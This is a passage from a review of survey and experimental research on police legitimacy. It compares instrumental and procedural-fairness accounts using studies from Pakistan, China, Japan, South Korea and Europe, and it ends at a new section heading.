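In November 2008, residents of a neighbourhood in Karachi caught three men they suspected of robbery, beat them and set them on fire. According to press reports, the residents justified the attack by saying the police were corrupt and ineffective. Tankebe and Asif examined which of these complaints better predicts approval of vigilante violence.

They used 516 interviews from Gulberg, Ravi and a third Lahore town, Wagah, on the Indian border. Asif also worked on the Lahore survey, and the two projects share two towns and many questions, so it is safer not to treat them as independent evidence.

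Support for vigilantes was high. Forty-nine percent of respondents thought it was all right for the public to beat up crime suspects, and 61% said that people who kill armed robbers should not be blamed. Three quarters thought it pointless to hand a suspect over to the police, because the police wouldn't bring him to justice.

Experience of corruption predicted support for vigilantes better than any other attitude or experience that Tankebe and Asif measured. The more often people had paid bribes, seen others pay them, or known officers to drop cases for friends and relatives, the more they approved of vigilantes (0.20). Respectful treatment had at most a weak effect. Fair decision-making, police responsiveness, neighbourhood security and the duty to obey had no detectable effect with the other factors held constant.

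Perceived effectiveness didn't predict support for vigilantes in Accra either but, unlike in Pakistan, neither did personal experience of corruption. The Pakistani questions covered favouritism as well as bribes, which may explain some of the difference. But Tankebe and Asif acknowledge that many of the people who reported corruption had taken part in it. People willing to break the law and bribe their way out of trouble may also be more willing to condone a beating, whatever they think of the police.

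Tankebe and Asif go too far in concluding that perceived effectiveness is irrelevant to support for vigilantism. Before any controls, neighbourhood security correlated with support for vigilantes almost as strongly as corruption did (−0.31, compared with 0.34). People in Ravi, a town with many rural migrants, felt the least safe and approved of vigilantes the most. The model controls for the respondent's town, and living in Ravi had the largest coefficient (0.35). If people there support vigilantes because the police protect them badly, the model counts that as an effect of living in Ravi instead of an effect of poor protection.

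Poor protection may help to explain why Ravi differs from the other towns, but within each town, experience of corruption better predicts who supports vigilantes. When the researchers analysed the towns separately, corruption predicted support in all three, while neither measure of effectiveness predicted it in any.

Fairness and duty were linked to support for vigilantes only in Ravi, where people who thought police decisions were fair (−0.23) and people who felt a duty to obey (−0.15) were less supportive. Tankebe and Asif suggest that fairness and duty matter only where people find them lacking. That doesn't fit their results for duty, since the average sense of duty didn't differ significantly between the towns. Ravi also had the most interviews (239, compared with 149 in Gulberg and 119 in Wagah), which made effects easier to detect there.

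### Telling villagers about faster courts

In *Trust in State and Nonstate Actors* (2020), Acemoglu, Cheema and colleagues used an experiment in rural Punjab to test whether better performance causes trust, though they studied courts rather than the police.

Villagers in Pakistan can take a dispute to a state court or to a *panchayat*, a council of village elders that operates outside the legal system. The panchayat is close, quick and cheap. Respondents estimated that a theft case costing 1,000 rupees to settle before the elders would cost about 23,000 in court, and court cases take two or three years on average.

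The researchers interviewed 2,986 men in 37 villages in 2015 and another 872 men in 2019. They told most of the men that a new judicial policy in the district of Multan had resolved 6,000 pending cases in two months and cut the backlog by 20%. They also said that the same policy now applied in the men's own district, where it might resolve most pending cases within a year. This news was true, and 98% said they hadn't heard it before.

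Before and after the news, the men said how likely they were to use each forum and played two games with real money. In one, they divided 250 rupees between themselves and a fund to help other people use the courts, then did the same with a fund to help people use panchayats. In the other, they could invest up to 250 rupees in a villager's case, expecting a return that depended on how effective the forum was. Later participants also rated how much they trusted each forum.

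| Measure | Courts, before | Courts, change | Panchayats, before | Panchayats, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected use (0 to 10) | 4.1 | +0.80 | 6.6 | −0.55 |
| Rupees given to the fund | 105 | +15 | 104 | −10 |
| Rupees invested in a case | 115 | +15 | 117 | −12 |
| Trust (0 to 10) | 4.9 | +0.87 | 6.5 | −0.24 |

The news improved the men's views of the courts on every measure. It also worsened their views of the panchayats, although it contained no information about them. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this drop to motivated reasoning, in which people adjust their beliefs to suit what they plan to do. On this account, a man who now expects to go to court has less reason to think well of the panchayats.

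The men may have answered as they did only out of politeness to an interviewer who had just praised the courts. To check, the researchers had the interviewer tell another group, instead of the news, that he really liked the state system but didn't know how good a job it was doing. Expected use of the courts rose by 0.28, so politeness probably explains part of the effect on what the men said. It explains little of the effect on what they did with their money, since hearing the interviewer's opinion produced no detectable change in how much they gave to the courts or invested in them.

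The effects on panchayats shrank more after this correction. Expected use still fell by 0.38 and investment by 7 rupees, but the 5-rupee fall in giving could be due to chance. The trust figures are also less reliable, because the researchers didn't give the bare opinion to the men who rated their trust. Some of the 0.87 may therefore reflect politeness.

The researchers ran two further checks in 2019. In one, 249 men put their money into sealed, untraceable envelopes and still gave more to the courts after the news. In the other, men drew envelopes at random. All the envelopes contained the same news, but some attributed it to the state broadcaster and others to private television channels. Men whose envelopes named the state broadcaster, which villagers trust more, increased their investment in the courts by 43 rupees, compared with 26 for the rest. Politeness can't easily explain that difference,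 because the interviewers treated both groups alike.

The village experiment is good evidence that believing an institution performs better makes people more willing to use it, and probably makes them trust it more. In the experiment, the belief about performance came first, whereas in the Lahore survey, ratings of police effectiveness could have predicted trust merely because people who already trusted the police rated them highly on everything.

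The experiment doesn't show that performance matters more than fairness, because nobody received news about fairness. The researchers could have told some villagers that judges now listen to both sides, and compared the effects. They focused on delays partly because people would welcome faster courts whatever they thought of judges' legitimacy or bias. For the same reason, a rise in expected use needn't mean that anyone felt more obliged to obey a judge. A man with a land dispute has more use for a court that will settle it this year. The money he gives to help others go to court is harder to explain by self-interest.

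The researchers also measured reactions during a single interview. They asked people where they expected to take a dispute, but did not follow people with disputes to see where they took them.

### From news to real disputes

Changing how the police work has proved harder than giving villagers good news. EGAP's *The Effects of Community Policing on Trust in Police and Crime*, a brief on field experiments in Pakistan and other countries, concludes that community policing didn't appear to reduce crime and in most cases didn't increase trust in the police. The Express Tribune reports that the obstacles in the Pakistani trial included limited resources, chronic understaffing and frequent transfers. The trials are therefore a poor test of whether people would trust police who actually improved.

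The team behind the courts experiment has since studied people with real disputes. *Safe Cities* (Acemoglu 2020), the registration of the new trial, describes a sample of 10,088 people who had called Punjab's police emergency number. The researchers randomly assigned them to six groups, and the intervention ran from June 2022 to February 2023. One group received no help. Another heard that a police complaints hotline had resolved 85% of its complaints on time in 2021, in five days on average. Two groups could speak to that hotline, and two could speak to a free legal advice service.

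J-PAL's *Safe Cities*, a page about the trial from a research centre that specialises in randomised experiments, reports that in recent surveys only 7% of city residents who reported a crime through the emergency number had their cases resolved formally by the state. Another 34% settled informally, and about half of those would have preferred to use the state's system but had given up on it. They gave up because it produced nothing, which is closer to the instrumental account than to the normative one.

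The trial may also help separate the effect of getting results from the effect of being treated considerately. For each service, one group received ordinary access and the other got extra help from a member of the research team, who introduced the caller, clarified anything confusing and rang back two or three days later. If the extra help raises trust in the police even where it doesn't settle more disputes, that would suggest considerate treatment matters in itself, although it would come from a researcher and not an officer. The registration, last updated in March 2024, contains no results, and J-PAL lists them as forthcoming.

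## What did studies in China and Japan find?

People in Accra and Lahore have an obvious reason to care about results, since their police so often fail to deliver any. Studies in China and Japan can test that explanation, because Japan has very little crime and, in most surveys, around nine in ten Chinese people say they trust their national government. If effectiveness outweighs fairness there too, bad policing can't be the whole reason. The Chinese answers should be interpreted more cautiously, though, because people in an authoritarian state may not tell an interviewer what they really think.

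### Police legitimacy in Chinese cities

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and Public Cooperation with Police*, surveyed about 1,000 residents of one Chinese city to see whether Tyler's theory holds there. According to Jackson, they measured legitimacy by the duty to obey, asking respondents whether they should follow police directives they didn't understand or agree with, and whether obeying officers' decisions was the right and proper thing to do.

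Effectiveness was the strongest predictor of this duty to obey the police. Fairness predicted both the duty and willingness to cooperate. Effectiveness and distributive justice influenced cooperation mainly through legitimacy. A shopkeeper in this city who thinks the police catch thieves therefore tends to feel more obliged to obey them, and so is more willing to help them. South Africans also treated effectiveness as a source of legitimacy, whereas in Accra it influenced cooperation directly.

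Sun and colleagues judged the key arguments of Tyler's model "largely supported". That is fair if the key arguments are that fairness matters and that legitimacy leads to cooperation. But Tyler also holds that fairness matters more than effectiveness as a source of legitimacy, and the survey's results contradict that claim. Jackson nevertheless cites the study as evidence that process matters most when people judge the police. Readers who relied on his review would wrongly think the study supports the normative account on this point, when it supports the instrumental one.

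The ranking is not very secure in either direction. The researchers found that answers meant to measure the same belief did not always hang together, and that answers meant to measure different beliefs were not clearly distinct. An earlier survey had run into similar trouble. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2013), in *One country, three populations*, questioned migrant workers, villagers and city dwellers, and found that they tended to conflate trust in how the police treat people with trust in what the police achieve. Where few people rate the police high on one and low on the other, accidents of wording or sampling can decide which coefficient comes out larger. (Tankebe's definition avoids the comparison by making effectiveness part of legitimacy, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Police Legitimacy and Citizen Cooperation in China*, started a dispute by testing it.)

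Results from Shanghai differ again. In *The mediating roles of law legitimacy and police legitimacy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) examined separately whether the legitimacy of the police and the legitimacy of the law link opinions of the police to cooperation. People who thought the police were fair trusted them more and were more willing to obey them. People who saw the law as legitimate were more willing to cooperate. Police legitimacy was the stronger link between fairness and cooperation. But the total effect of fairness on cooperation was not statistically significant, while police effectiveness promoted cooperation directly, as it did in Accra.

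Fairness may have had no detectable total effect on cooperation because a negative direct effect offset the positive effect through legitimacy, or because the estimates were too imprecise. If the coefficients reflect causal effects, police in Shanghai would get more tip-offs by solving more crimes than by training officers to be more polite.

Gao and Zhao (2018), in *Legitimacy versus morality*, gave an online questionnaire to 1,000 Shanghai drivers and found that fairness had the strongest link with legitimacy, ahead of effectiveness and distributive justice. Tyler would predict this order, but the 2017 survey found the reverse. The samples and questions differ, so the contrast may have nothing to do with the cities. Even so, we can't simply list China among the places where effectiveness is the main source of legitimacy.

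More recent research has moved away from that comparison. In *Who Questions the Legitimacy of Law?*, Wang and Dai (2025) used 3,475 people's answers to a 2015 national survey in China. They sorted people by patterns in their answers about the duty to obey the law and normative alignment with it, and found four groups, which they named contented, relatively satisfied, ordinary and cynical conformists. The groups differed in how fair they thought procedures were, so the link between fairness and legitimacy is not confined to a few large cities. However, the analysis considered fairness alongside background characteristics and did not compare it with effectiveness. In *Neighbourhood Social Control and Police Legitimacy*, Wu and Liu (2025) surveyed 2,245 residents of a Chinese city to examine another possible source of police legitimacy, the control that neighbours, semi-official bodies and the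 authorities exercise over a neighbourhood.

### Why Chinese students and drivers obey the law

Most of these surveys ask whether people would help the police. In *Police Legitimacy and Compliance With the Law Among Chinese Youth*, Liu and Liu (2018) note that very few researchers outside the West have asked whether legitimacy predicts obedience. They questioned 711 high-school students. Jackson describes the students as a convenience sample from Guangzhou, meaning they were easy to reach, and reports that the offences covered ranged from vandalism and shoplifting to burglary, drug dealing and animal abuse.

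Students supported the police more if they thought the police were fair or shared their values. Students who supported the police more were in turn more law-abiding. Feeling obliged to obey the police was not an important predictor of compliance.

That last result is a problem for the theory. A duty to obey ought to explain why a teenager doesn't steal, even if it never explained very well why a witness would call the police. About 83% of the students seem to have reported committing none of the offences, which leaves little variation to explain. But this can't be the whole reason duty didn't predict compliance, because support for the police did predict it among the same students.

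Students who thought the police distributed outcomes fairly also complied more, even after accounting for their support for the police. Students whom the police had questioned complied less, but we can learn little from this, because the police presumably question students who get into trouble.

Gao and Zhao asked the drivers about four kinds of law: public disturbance, ordinary traffic offences, distracted driving and illegal downloading. For all four, believing that the behaviour was wrong predicted compliance more strongly than legitimacy or any other motive. Legitimacy mattered for only some of them. One would expect this from Terpstra's distinction between personal morality and legitimacy. A driver may respect the traffic police and still download films illegally because he sees no harm in it.

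Self-interest also played a part. Among the Shanghai drivers, the perceived severity of the penalty predicted compliance with all four kinds of law, but the perceived chance of getting caught had no significant effect. This differs from Tyler's review of deterrence research, which concluded that punishment works chiefly through the perceived chance of getting caught. One guess is that drivers who pass a camera at every junction take detection for granted and think only about the fine.

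An online questionnaire for drivers in one rich city can't support Gao and Zhao's conclusion that China is "a law-abiding society governed by morality". The importance of morality isn't peculiar to China either, since it also mattered in the British survey on buying stolen goods. But the drivers' answers do show that a study which leaves out morality may attribute morality's influence to legitimacy.

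### Trust in village leaders and national leaders

Political scientists have asked a similar question about the Chinese state as a whole. The conventional view is that the Communist Party has performance legitimacy, meaning people accept its rule because it has made them richer. The alternative is procedural legitimacy, which comes from how officials gain, hold and use power.

Birney (2017), in *Beyond Performance Legitimacy*, used a 2012 national survey of 2,300 people in 80 places to compare the two. Birney measured legitimacy by trust in leaders, as is common in research on China, at three levels of government. On a scale from 0 to 3, average trust was 1.64 for village or neighbourhood leaders, 2.13 for provincial leaders and 2.46 for national leaders. Only 8% of respondents expressed distrust of the national leadership.

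Contented people may rate everything about a government highly, so where possible Birney asked about experiences instead of opinions. Respondents said whether they could take part in nominating candidates for local elections, and whether they had seen information on how to contact officials or send them suggestions. They also said whether they, their family or close friends had experienced corruption in the past three years, or whether township leaders in their area had been corrupt. Twenty-three percent reported some exposure to corruption.

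The table gives standardised coefficients from Birney's basic model. An asterisk marks figures that could be due to chance.

| Predictor of trust | Local leaders | Provincial leaders | National leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open local elections | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03* |
| Ways to contact officials | 0.11 | 0.06* | 0.00* |
| Exposure to corruption | −0.22 | −0.10 | −0.02* |
| Family income | 0.08* | 0.08 | 0.04* |
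| County economic growth | −0.05* | 0.05* | 0.07* |
| Saw health insurance information | 0.01* | 0.03* | 0.09 |
| Traditional values | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Procedures mattered most for trust in local leaders. Villagers who had seen a township official take a bribe trusted their village leaders less, and trusted provincial leaders somewhat less too, although they had probably never met one. Their trust in national leaders hardly changed. Birney suggests that people have so little contact with the central government that they can dismiss a bad experience as an exception.

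Leaders might also permit open elections only where people already trust them, in which case trust would be causing the elections. To check, Birney used differences in when provinces began holding village elections. Provinces that started early had developed better systems for running them, for reasons that should be unrelated to the popularity of today's village leaders. When Birney used only this source of variation, elections still predicted trust in local leaders, but their link with trust in provincial leaders was no longer statistically significant.

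The evidence that performance supports the national leadership is weaker than the conventional view implies. County growth, family income and recent hardship did not predict trust in national leaders. The only performance measure that did was whether people had seen information about health insurance in the past year, and those people may have been responding to government publicity as much as to better health care. Traditional values had a larger coefficient, but Birney measured them with questions about following customs, making one's parents proud and teaching children obedience, none of which were about politics. A farmer who trusts national leaders because he was brought up to respect his elders fits neither the instrumental account nor Tyler's version of the normative account. All the predictors together explained only 9% of the variation in trust in national leaders.

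People meet police officers in person, as they meet village officials, so fairness could matter to how Chinese people see the local police even if it has little to do with how they see the national government. This evidence is about trust in political leaders, though, which isn't the same as police legitimacy.

### How frankly do people answer in China?

Suppose an interviewer asks a schoolteacher in Chengdu whether she trusts the central government. She may say yes because she does, because she fears someone will pass on her answer, or because criticising the government to a stranger seems improper. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people say they trust the government when they don't.

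Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people in China online. They showed one group a list of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police, and asked how many, but not which, they trusted. A second group saw the same list with the central government added. If the first group trusted an average of 2.20 items and the second 2.97 (invented figures), the difference of 0.77 would mean that about 77% of people trusted the central government, though no individual would have revealed an opinion of it. The researchers also asked everyone directly about the central government.

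In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick used the same method in two online surveys in 2020, each with about 2,000 people. They matched their samples to the census on age, gender, income and province. The table shows the direct answers beside the estimates from the lists. The direct answers in the last three rows come from the June survey.

| Opinion | Asked directly | List experiment | Source |
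|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | 90% | 77% | Nicholson and Huang |
| Trusts the local government | 72% | 67% | Nicholson and Huang |
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% | Carter and colleagues |
| Thinks the government works for the people | 91% | about 65% | Carter and colleagues |
| Thinks China's system of government is the best | 86% | just over 50% | Carter and colleagues |

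Fear of repression was also much more common than people admitted. When asked directly in June, 64% of respondents said they would not join a protest, and only 8% of those gave fear as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of all respondents indicated that fear would keep them away.

Researchers disagree about how large the exaggeration is. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, put it at 16 to 22 percentage points on four common questions. The political scientist Wenfang Tang, who used face-to-face interviews in 2012 and 2013, found only 4 points. Carter and colleagues object that some items on Tang's lists were easy to verify, such as attending a sports match every week, and that people in face-to-face surveys sometimes count the items on their fingers in front of the interviewer. They think even their own lists may understate the opposition,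 since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either.

Some of the exaggeration may have causes other than fear. Nicholson and Huang found that people who habitually adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other people did. Some of the trust is also probably real. Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, in *In Government We Trust*, used a test of automatic associations and found that the Chinese public holds implicit trust in government, but this was unrelated to the trust that people reported in questionnaires. Carter and colleagues doubt that such tests remove the effect of fear, because people who have absorbed the threat of repression may link "government" with "good" just as quickly as people who admire the government.

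Majorities still supported the government on nearly every measure, so the surveys have some value as a guide to levels of trust. It is harder to tell how concealment affects the comparisons between fairness and effectiveness, which depend on correlations. The correlations would be unchanged if everyone exaggerated by the same amount, but Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust while those with low incomes did not. Birney's finding that richer families trust provincial leaders more could therefore partly reflect greater caution among the rich.

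Concealment can even reverse the apparent difference between two groups. When Carter and colleagues asked directly, members of the Han majority were less likely than ethnic minorities to say that they supported Xi. In the list experiments, however, Han support was about 20 points higher than minority support.

Concealment also affects the gap in trust between central and local government. When Nicholson and Huang asked directly, trust in the central government was 18 points higher than trust in local government. In the list estimates, which are imprecise, it was about 10 points higher. Part of the gap in direct answers seems to arise because people are more careful about what they say of national leaders. Birney checked for signs of fear by comparing the 40% of interviews where another adult was present with the rest, and found no consistent difference in the answers. This is stronger evidence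 against embarrassment in front of a relative than against fear of the state.

If frightened respondents gave top marks to everything in the police surveys, fairness, effectiveness, duty and cooperation would all correlate, and the scales would be hard to tell apart, as they were in the 2017 study. This would inflate the apparent support for both accounts. Fear could also bias the comparison between them. People may feel safer complaining that the police never recover stolen bicycles than saying that officers abuse people. If so, they would answer more honestly about effectiveness than about fairness, and effectiveness would look like the better predictor. These list experiments can't show whether this happened, because they measured attitudes to the government and the party. Nicholson and Huang put the police among the items that were supposed to be harmless.

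Comparisons with the United States or Britain are even riskier. Robinson and Tannenberg warn that surveys comparing support across different types of regime may be biased if people hide their views more under one type than another.

### Duty and cooperation in Japan and South Korea

The Japanese have much less reason to fear their government than the Chinese do, but their answers fit the theory no better. The main evidence is a national survey that the criminologists Masahiro Tsushima and Koichi Hamai reported in *Public Cooperation with the Police in Japan* (2015). They measured legitimacy as normative alignment and the duty to obey, as researchers had done in South Africa and across Europe, so their results are easier to compare than most.

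Jackson reports that fairness predicted normative alignment better than effectiveness did, but that effectiveness was the more important predictor of the duty to obey. The results in Lahore were nearly the reverse, as effectiveness was the stronger predictor of trust and fairness was the only significant predictor of duty. The Lahore survey measured trust instead of alignment, so the two surveys aren't exactly comparable. High crime might explain why people's sense of duty would depend on police effectiveness in Johannesburg, but it can't explain the result in Japan.

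A respectful attitude to authority doesn't explain it either, at least not throughout East Asia. Lee, Hamm and Lee (2022), in *Instrumental and normative pathways to police legitimacy*, expected South Koreans to care more about results than fairness because South Korea has a relatively high "power distance", a measure of how far people accept unequal power. They found the opposite among a convenience sample of college students. Fairness predicted both how trustworthy the students thought the police were and how obliged they felt to obey them, while effectiveness predicted only trustworthiness. The students don't represent the whole country, but in what predicted their sense of duty, they resembled the respondents in Lahore more than those in Japan.

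In the Japanese survey, neither duty nor alignment predicted whether people would report a crime or give the police information. Nearly everyone said they were very willing to help, which left little variation for any belief to explain, so the result is weaker evidence against the normative account than it first appears.

Tsushima and Hamai offered their own explanations, three of which Tsushima (2022) lists in *Trust in the Police Force, Police Legitimacy, and the Intent to Offend*: the word "duty" in the questions does not fit Japanese society well, people know little about the police, and they expect little from them because the country is so safe. Tsushima and Hamai also suggested that Japan's low crime is due less to the police than to informal order, in which people watch and sanction one another. If that is right, a woman in Osaka who reports a break-in may do so because her neighbours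 would expect it, whatever she thinks of the local officers. They also suggested that the Japanese have a different sense of citizenship, partly because Japan had no equivalent of the French or American revolution, but this is much harder to test.

Tsushima later studied compliance among teenagers in the Kansai region, which includes Osaka. The 422 ninth-graders who were asked about the police also read two short stories and answered questions that measured how inclined they would be to break the law. Those who trusted the police were more likely to see them as legitimate, and those who saw them as legitimate were less inclined to offend. Trust itself did not significantly predict the inclination to offend, although it did in 18 of 27 other countries in the same international project. Self-control was the strongest predictor.

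Tsushima concludes that the Japanese data "reject" the procedural justice model. That seems too strong, because trust was associated with legitimacy, and legitimacy with the intention to obey the law. Both associations were modest, so the effect of trust on compliance through legitimacy is small, and a survey of 422 students can easily miss it.

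## Does procedural fairness matter most across Europe?

Nearly every survey described so far covered a single country or city and used its own questionnaire. If effectiveness counts for more in Accra than in New York, the reason may be differences in the people, the police or the questions. Researchers in Europe tried to rule out the last explanation by asking the same questions in 28 countries at about the same time.

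### The European Social Survey questions

Academics run the European Social Survey, a study of public attitudes, every two years. Part of the questionnaire stays the same, and research teams compete to add questions on their own topics. For the fifth round, which began in late 2010, the criminologist Mike Hough, with Jackson, Bradford and others, won space for 45 questions on the police and the criminal courts. They designed the questions to test Tyler's theory combined with Beetham's idea of shared values.

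Interviewers visited people at home and spent about 20 minutes on these questions. *Police fairness and legitimacy across the post-communist divide in Europe* (Bačak and Apel, 2021) reports that each country aimed for 1,500 interviews and a response rate of at least 70%. The countries were supposed to draw probability samples, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. Not all countries met these standards, but their samples still represent whole populations much better than samples from seven areas of Accra or two towns in Lahore.

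The table paraphrases the main questions about the police, which Jackson and colleagues print in *Trust and legitimacy across Europe*.

| Topic | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How successful are the police at preventing violent crime? At catching burglars? How quickly would they reach a violent crime near your home? | 0 to 10 |
| Procedural fairness | How often do the police treat people with respect? Make fair, impartial decisions? Explain their decisions when asked? | Four options, from "not at all often" to "very often" |
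| Duty to obey | How far is it your duty to back police decisions you disagree with? To follow instructions you don't understand or agree with? To do so when you dislike how the police treat you? | 0 to 10 |
| Normative alignment | Do the police share your sense of right and wrong? Do they stand up for values that matter to people like you? Do you generally support how they act? | Five options, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" |

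Interviewers also asked whether the police treat rich and poor victims equally, how often officers take bribes, and whether the respondent would report a crime or identify a suspect. A few questions covered offences the respondent had committed in the past five years.

These questions separate fairness from effectiveness better than the Lahore questions did. For example, a woman in Lisbon can say that officers are polite but bad at catching burglars. The questionnaire's layout could still have affected the comparison. Interviewers asked about duty straight after fairness, which may have encouraged people to connect the two. But people rated both duty and effectiveness from 0 to 10, so a habit of choosing high numbers would make those two look related.

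The last question about alignment is a bigger problem, because people who say they support how the police usually act may simply mean that the police treat people properly. Fairness would then predict alignment partly because the questions about the two overlap.

### How Europeans rated their police

By early 2012 the survey had released data from 52,041 interviews in 26 countries, including Israel. The next table shows the countries with the most and least favourable answers to six of the questions.

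| Question | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Would the police arrive quickly? | Switzerland (average 6.5 out of 10) | Ukraine (4.2) |
| Do they treat people with respect? | Denmark, Finland, Norway, Spain | Ukraine, Russia, Israel |
| Do they treat rich and poor victims equally? | Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Estonia | Ukraine, Greece, Russia, Slovakia, Israel |
| Is it your duty to follow instructions you don't understand or agree with? | Denmark, Finland, Norway, Israel | Russia, Ukraine, Slovenia |
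| Do they share your sense of right and wrong? | Denmark, France, Sweden, Norway | Estonia, Cyprus, Poland, Russia |
| Do they take bribes? | Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden | Ukraine, Russia, Bulgaria, Slovakia |

People's views of how respectful their police were varied much more between countries than their expectations of how quickly the police would arrive. Respondents in the Nordic countries gave favourable answers to almost every question, while those in Russia and Ukraine gave unfavourable ones.

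A single question can be misleading, though. Estonians were among the least likely to say that the police share their sense of right and wrong, but Estonia ranked eighth among the 26 countries on a scale that combined all three alignment questions.

National averages also hide differences within countries. *Trust in Justice* (Jackson, Pooler and colleagues, 2011) analysed the first 20 countries to deliver data. People who were struggling on their income were more likely to say that the police treat poor victims worse. The gap was especially clear in countries such as the Netherlands, Denmark and Finland, where the average answer was favourable.

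Israel ranked 24th of 26 countries on both fairness and alignment but third on the duty to obey. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory is about individuals, not countries. Israelis may feel a strong duty to obey the police for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as a sense of national danger, while those who think the police are fair still feel it more strongly than those who don't.

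Respect for the law also followed a different pattern from respect for the police. Agreement that all laws should be strictly obeyed was highest in Bulgaria, Greece, Croatia, Russia and Ukraine, and lowest in Sweden, Denmark, Germany and Norway. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the word "strictly" appeals to people with an authoritarian outlook. Another possibility is that people who see a lot of lawbreaking are keener for others to obey the law strictly.

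### Fairness and effectiveness in 26 countries

The first test of the theory across these countries appeared in *The drivers of police legitimacy* and in its Spanish version, *¿De qué depende la legitimidad de la policía?* (Hough, Jackson and Bradford, 2013). The researchers fitted a separate model for each country to estimate how strongly effectiveness, procedural fairness and distributive justice each predicted legitimacy with the other two held constant.

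People who thought the police were fair felt a stronger duty to obey, and this association was statistically significant in all 26 countries. Effectiveness and distributive justice predicted duty much less consistently. Fairness was also the most important predictor of normative alignment. That association was positive in every country, but generally smaller than the one with duty.

Statistical significance in all 26 countries makes chance an implausible explanation. It doesn't show that the effect is large, because with about 2,000 interviews per country, even a modest association will be significant.

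Hough and colleagues conclude that fairness is the strongest "and/or" most consistent predictor of legitimacy. This wording allows for fairness to be the most consistent predictor across Europe without being the strongest in every country. They acknowledge that other factors may be very important in particular places.

They measured a third part of legitimacy, the belief that the police act lawfully, using questions about corruption. The theory did worse here. Procedural fairness and effectiveness were both weak and inconsistent predictors, while distributive justice seemed to have a stronger association with this belief. The researchers suggest that people may see corruption as a cause of unequal service. If a restaurant owner can pay for extra patrols, his neighbours may well conclude that the police are corrupt and favour the rich.

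Hough and colleagues had not finished analysing the effects of legitimacy on behaviour, but their early results showed that alignment strongly predicted cooperation in all the countries, while duty predicted it in only some. That supports Jackson's doubt that a readiness to obey orders would lead people to volunteer help. Compliance was harder to analyse because the questions about past offences worked badly.

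### Effectiveness and legitimacy in Britain

Britain was the most notable exception to the weak results for police effectiveness. People there who thought the police were effective felt a stronger duty to obey them, even with fairness held constant. This surprised Hough and colleagues because earlier British studies had found only weak links between effectiveness and legitimacy.

In Britain, effectiveness may be related to alignment as well as to the sense of duty. The evidence therefore doesn't clearly show that effectiveness increases duty without influencing alignment, which would be a sharper version of the split in Japan. Hough and colleagues single out Britain only for the link between effectiveness and duty, but they also report a separate British model, built to explain compliance, in which effectiveness was significantly related to alignment too. In that model, effectiveness was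 unrelated only to the belief that the police act lawfully.

In *Policing by Consent*, Jackson and colleagues also used the British interviews to check whether the theory's correlations merely reflect personality. Trusting people may rate the police as fair, see them as legitimate and offer to help them just because they think well of everyone. The researchers therefore added measures of trust in other people and in politicians. People who scored high on these also tended to trust the police, but the links between contact with the police, trust, legitimacy and cooperation did not weaken.

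They did the same for a liking for order, authority and tradition, this time in their model of compliance. Most links held up, except the one between seeing the police as legitimate and feeling obliged to obey the law, which weakened.

These checks make it less likely that the correlations are due to a generally trusting or obedient character. They can't rule out that some people rate the police highly on every question simply because they like them. They also don't help separate the effects of fairness from those of effectiveness. Peacock (2020), in *Dominance analysis of police legitimacy's regressors*, describes overlap between predictors as a common problem in models of legitimacy.

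### Sweden, the Netherlands and Belgium

Researchers have also used the survey to test the theory in single countries. Van Damme, Pauwels and Svensson's *Why do Swedes cooperate with the police?* found that Swedes who thought the police were fair were more willing to cooperate with them. Normative alignment and the duty to obey both mediated this effect. The model left a large share of the variation in willingness to cooperate unexplained, as Sunshine and Tyler's had for compliance in New York. Fair treatment may therefore be an important influence on whether Swedes report a burglary without predicting well which of them will.

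*Police legitimacy*, a study of 1,442 Dutch respondents, found that legitimacy was more strongly related to procedural fairness than to distributive justice or effectiveness.

In Belgium, however, Van Damme's *The Roots and Routes to Compliance and Citizens' Cooperation* tested the theory's main assumptions on interview data and found little evidence for them. This is awkward for the theory because the Swedish study used the same survey and questions and shared one of the researchers.

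The Belgian result also seems to conflict with the 26-country test, in which Belgians who thought the police were fair felt a stronger duty to obey. Both results could hold if the theory failed in Belgium at a later step, between legitimacy and behaviour. A woman in Ghent might respect the police because they are fair but decide whether to report a theft on other grounds, such as whether her insurer requires it. Differences in how the researchers built their models could also explain the conflict.

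Bad relations with the police probably don't explain this, because Belgians who had had contact with officers were among the most satisfied in Europe, along with Swedes, Norwegians, Finns and Danes.

### The 30-country study

*Why do people cooperate with the police and criminal courts?* (Jackson, Kuha and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test so far, using nationally representative surveys from 30 countries in Europe and beyond. In most of these countries, the normative account explained cooperation with the police better than an instrumental account based on effectiveness and fear of crime.

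Fairness was consistently the strongest predictor of police legitimacy, and it mattered most in countries where people widely see the police as fair and inclusive. The researchers treat that reputation as a sign that people think the police represent a group they belong to.

If this pattern is causal, treating people fairly gains the police the least legitimacy in the countries where their reputation is worst. A new chief there might train every officer to be polite and see little change in how the public regards the force. However, the study compares countries and didn't follow any of them through a reform, so it doesn't show what would happen as a police force's reputation improved.

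The data are probably much older than the article. Jackson and colleagues noted in 2012 that national surveys in South Africa and the United States had already included comparable questions. Those two countries and the 28 in the European survey make 30, the same number as in a 2019 factor analysis. If the new study uses the same set, most of its interviews date from around 2010 and 2011, long before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. National levels of trust may have changed greatly since then, though the links between fairness and legitimacy may be more stable.

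If that is right, the 2013 and 2026 studies are not independent confirmations of the theory, because they analyse largely the same interviews. Hough, Jackson and Bradford also worked on both studies and helped to write the questions. The South African results would also be in some tension, because effectiveness had correlated with legitimacy more strongly than fairness had there. Fairness could still be the stronger predictor once the other factors are held constant.

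### Encounters with the police in former communist countries

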